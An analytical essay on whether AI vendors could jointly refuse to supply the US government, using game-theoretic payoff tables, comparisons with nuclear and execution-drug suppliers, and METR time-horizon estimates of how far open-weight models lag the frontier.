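The table compares AI vendors refusing the US government with two earlier groups of suppliers, on five conditions that mattered in the historical cases.

| Condition | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Execution drugs | AI vendors and the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable suppliers | Seven at the start | 25 approved makers, plus pharmacies | Three at or near the frontier, more behind them |
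| No willing outsider | Not met: Pakistan sold centrifuges | Not met: pharmacies sold in secret | Not met: eight companies signed in May 2026 |
| Penalty for selling | National export law, American pressure | Bad publicity, European licences | Criticism and resignations |
| Detectable breaches | Complete plants yes, parts often no | Rarely, under secrecy laws | Contracts often, uses rarely |
| Hard to make at home | Reprocessing plants yes, basic centrifuges less so | No, as states had other methods | Leading models yes, but open-weight models are free to copy |

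The number of companies that would have to refuse depends on how good a model the government needs. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the government needed a model of that quality, only those three companies would have to refuse. But much government work doesn't need the best model, and more companies can supply weaker ones. In February, people involved did not see xAI's Grok as a full alternative to Claude, but by the end of August it was on the Pentagon's main AI platform.

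Several of these suppliers have already chosen to sell. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Some of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the list overstates the number of independent model makers. Reflection is a start-up that makes open models (DW), which it could not later withdraw.

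Under the earlier model of refusal, suppliers may sustain a joint refusal better under one government's law than under several. That helps when the government wants them to refuse. Here the government is the target, so sharing its law makes it more likely that they will all sell.

The main penalty for selling to governments has come from employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. A Google director left in June, calling the decision "unavoidable" (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). In October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, over military work (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

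Losing a leading researcher can hurt an AI company more than losing a salesperson would hurt a drug company, but that risk didn't stop Google from taking classified military work. AINews reported that more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military contracts, and Google signed one the next day. In 2018, a similar protest had persuaded the company to give up Project Maven. Fortune (2026) reads the contrast as a sign that employees have lost influence since then.

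Vendors look strongest on the condition of home production, because a government that wanted to train a leading model itself would have to hire scarce researchers and obtain a great deal of computing power, which could take years. But it could start with the models that vendors had already installed on its systems and add open-weight ones.

### When the target can punish refusal

In most state-led restrictions, a powerful government punished companies that sold anyway, as the United States did under CoCom and in its sanctions on Russia. An AI company that refuses to sell to its own government may instead suffer for that refusal.

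In the model of refusal, a vendor refuses if q·v + s ≥ m, where q is the chance that all the others refuse, v is the value it puts on denial and m is its profit from the sale. A negative s can represent a punishment for refusing, and lowering s has the same effect as raising m. The table uses the earlier example, in which v = 10, m = 4 and three other vendors each refuse with probability 0.8. The last column shows how likely each of the others must be to refuse before this vendor will too.

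| s | Value of refusing (q·v + s) | Choice, given m = 4 | Probability needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | Refuse | 74% |
| −1 | 4.1 | Refuse | 79% |
| −2 | 3.1 | Sell | 84% |
| −4 | 1.1 | Sell | 93% |
| −6 | −0.9 | Sell | 100% |

A punishment of 2 is enough to make this vendor sell, although it cares about denial as much as before. If the punishment is greater than 6, it sells even when it is certain all the others will refuse.

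Real punishments could be far larger. Anthropic says it lost business worth at least ten times its Pentagon contract, Reuters reported. If the contract corresponds to m = 4, a loss ten times as large would be s = −40. Anthropic refused anyway, so it must have valued its two bans very highly, expected a milder punishment, or counted on the courts to block the punishment.

The courts therefore affect every vendor's decision. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic also says the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's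 demands. If the full court agreed with Anthropic, s would move closer to zero for its rivals as well.

Vendors that insist on common terms could withstand a punishment that would break a full refusal. Suppose a contract with restrictions would still earn each vendor 3, and the government would accept the restrictions if every vendor insisted on them. If a vendor values preventing the forbidden uses at 10, holding out is worth 0.512 × (10 + 3) − 2, or about 4.7, which is more than the 4 it would earn by giving in. But if the government has only a 50% chance of accepting the restrictions, holding out is worth about 3.9 and the vendor gives in.

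Each vendor might also expect a smaller punishment if all of them refused. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to replace it, but blacklisting every leading vendor would deprive the government of the models it wanted. The model would then have two stable outcomes, much as before. Either every vendor refuses and the government hesitates to punish them, or every vendor sells and the government could easily punish any that refused.

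If Washington can't play vendors off against each other, it could try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic, or write contracts that make refusal harder. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), officials are drafting procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A vendor could still decline a new contract but could no longer add restrictions to an existing one.

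### What would the government lose?

A government that no vendor would supply could still run open-weight models. One way to estimate what it would lose is to use the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

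If open-weight models follow the same path L months later, their share of the frontier's time horizon is

2^(−L/3.6).

A six-month lag gives 2^(−1.67) ≈ 0.31, or just under a third.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general capability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months by fitting METR's earlier data. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

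The table converts each lag into a share of the frontier's time horizon.

| Open-weight models | Lag | Share of frontier's time horizon | Equivalent if the frontier is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall (Raschka) | 93 days | 56% | 15 hours |
| Fit to METR data (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 43% | 12 hours |
| Best American (Raschka) | 177 days | 33% | 9 hours |
| Best on cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 26–31% | 7–8.5 hours |

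The Pentagon might reject Chinese models on security grounds, in which case the third row is the best guide.

These figures assume that a lag on one index translates directly into a lag in time horizon, and that both kinds of model keep improving at the same rate. Mozilla found that open models had been improving faster, which would narrow the gap. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they may be a poor guide to intelligence analysis or planning. The hours are also much less certain than the shares. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

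The calculation also assumes that somebody keeps publishing models and that the government has the computing power to run them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing as well as AI. If they withdrew both, the government would lose much more than the table shows. If Amazon and Nvidia joined the refusal and stopped publishing models, American open-weight models would probably fall further behind.

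Switching models could temporarily set a government back more than the lag would. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and on METR's trend the time horizon of frontier models would double twice in that time. Installed models that started at the frontier and received no updates would have about a quarter of the frontier's time horizon by the end of the switch. A government that already had open-weight models running as a backup could avoid most of this setback.

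Whether a third of the frontier's horizon is enough depends on the task. A model with a nine-hour horizon can complete about half of the programming tasks that would take a person nine hours, and a larger share of shorter ones. Translating documents, searching records and summarising reports take a person minutes or hours. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) thought that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable.

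A lag matters more when a government is competing with a rival. If two governments are looking for weaknesses in each other's networks, one using a model only as good as the best from six months ago may find too few, or find them too late. A full refusal would therefore probably do the most damage in areas such as cyber defence, where many vendors would want their government to have good models.

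A joint refusal might do little to prevent mass surveillance, one of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Surveillance mostly requires a model to repeat a short task, such as matching a name to an anonymous message, a very large number of times. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites research showing that language models could already identify anonymous writers on a large scale. If today's open-weight models are good enough for that, a joint refusal could make surveillance slower or less accurate but probably wouldn't prevent it. For autonomous weapons, reliability and the speed of a small onboard computer may matter more than the time horizon, so the time-horizon calculation has little bearing on them.

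### Attempts at a common position

The employees' letter came closest to asking for a coordinated supply restriction. According to *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*, the signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." In terms of the model, the signatories were trying to raise q.

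The Decoder counted about 175 signatories from Google and almost 50 from OpenAI early on. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). Each company could see from the signatures what some of its rival's employees wanted, but the signatures did not commit either company's managers, who would decide whether to sign with the Pentagon.

For about a day, a common position among managers also looked possible. On 26 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He listed mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons among OpenAI's own red lines, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported. But he also wrote that he hoped to reach a deal for classified work. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, says he was already negotiating that deal when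 he expressed support for Anthropic's position, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

OpenAI broke no agreement, because Altman had not promised to refuse supply if Anthropic did. OpenAI shared Anthropic's stated limits but relied more on technical safeguards to protect them, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions in the contract. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safeguards. Google later agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The three companies thus expressed similar limits but kept very different amounts of control. This roughly fits Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market, in which suppliers relax their terms to win contracts, though Google might have accepted the same terms without competition.

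Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind over the deal, tried to strengthen its limits from inside the company. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, his proposal, would have created a seven-seat review body, given two of the seats to Google's cloud division, and capped any delay at ten days. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that the company never evaluated his plan. Such a body could make it harder for one company to abandon its terms quietly, but rivals could still offer looser ones.

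The four biggest AI labs did take a common position on a different subject. Within nine hours of each other on 12 September, they endorsed slower development of their models (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In July, about a thousand employees of AI companies had called for government regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also been discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

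These events show that the rivals can coordinate quickly in public, but a slowdown would be easier to enforce than a joint refusal. Each company benefits when its competitors slow down, and if one speeds up, the others can do the same. If one company broke a joint refusal by supplying the government, supplying it in response would defeat the refusal's purpose. The companies also wanted government help with the slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the proposals depended on collaboration between companies and, to some extent, on regulation, and that competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition were obstacles. All three would also hinder a joint refusal.

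Vendors could agree on common usage terms and publish them through a standards body. Competition law could be another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer or fix the terms of sale may be illegal.

### Could anyone see a breach?

A vendor could break an agreement on common terms by secretly accepting looser ones. The Pentagon is the kind of large buyer that Stigler expected to win secret concessions, and it can classify its contracts. It announced which companies had signed its May agreements, but Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full details of Google's contract are classified. The July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the protections against misuse in its contracts.

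The government might also break the terms after every vendor had obtained them, and the vendors might not notice, just as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI's early ideas for its Pentagon deal, as Axios described them, would have addressed part of this problem. The company wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models, and it wanted to keep the models in the cloud and off devices such as autonomous weapons. Cleared researchers could learn of a breach, but they could not lawfully tell a rival vendor about classified operations, so each vendor might know only whether the government was respecting the terms in that vendor's own contract.

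An independent inspector with access to all the contracts and usage records could close that gap. Nuclear suppliers rely on the IAEA in a similar way, but its inspectors visit buyers that have agreed to inspection, and the Pentagon has shown no sign of agreeing. Congressional committees would be more realistic inspectors, since some already oversee classified programmes. They could check the terms without publishing them, but vendors would have to trust the committees' judgement.

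Vendors could instead train models to refuse forbidden requests. This would enforce the terms without monitoring users, as long as the vendor controlled the model's safety settings and users could not bypass them. The military also worries about this kind of control more than any other.

### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of joint limits argue that AI could help a government abuse its power before the law catches up. The essay on Windows on Theory treats domestic surveillance as especially dangerous because governments have unique power over the people they govern. It adds that governments sometimes buy commercially available data to get around limits on surveillance. Congress has not passed a law that would enforce the vendors' red lines, so "any lawful use" may permit things that legislators never considered. On this view, vendors that agree on a few limits provide a temporary check,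 which one vendor can't provide alone because the government will buy from another.

The objection to a joint refusal is that elected governments answer to voters and courts, whereas AI executives mostly answer to shareholders. Defence officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use, and that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) extends the point beyond usage terms, arguing that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can narrow what a military is able to do. It proposes making models replaceable so that no vendor's decision binds the state.

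A government can replace a single vendor that refuses, as Anthropic found, but not if every vendor refuses. That makes a joint refusal both a more effective check on abuse and a greater transfer of power to a few companies. Vendors could also use that power to resist regulation or to deny a new government tools that its predecessor had used freely.

The objection is strongest against refusing all supply, since that would also deprive the government of AI for defence against cyberattacks and for ordinary administration. It is weaker against a short list of published limits that vendors would drop if Congress voted to authorise the prohibited uses. Elected representatives would then make the final decision, though they would have to make it openly. Vendors who believed a use was deeply wrong might refuse even after such a vote, as some drug companies refuse to supply drugs for lawful executions.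 They would be relying on a right not to take part, and could no longer claim to be leaving the decision to Congress.
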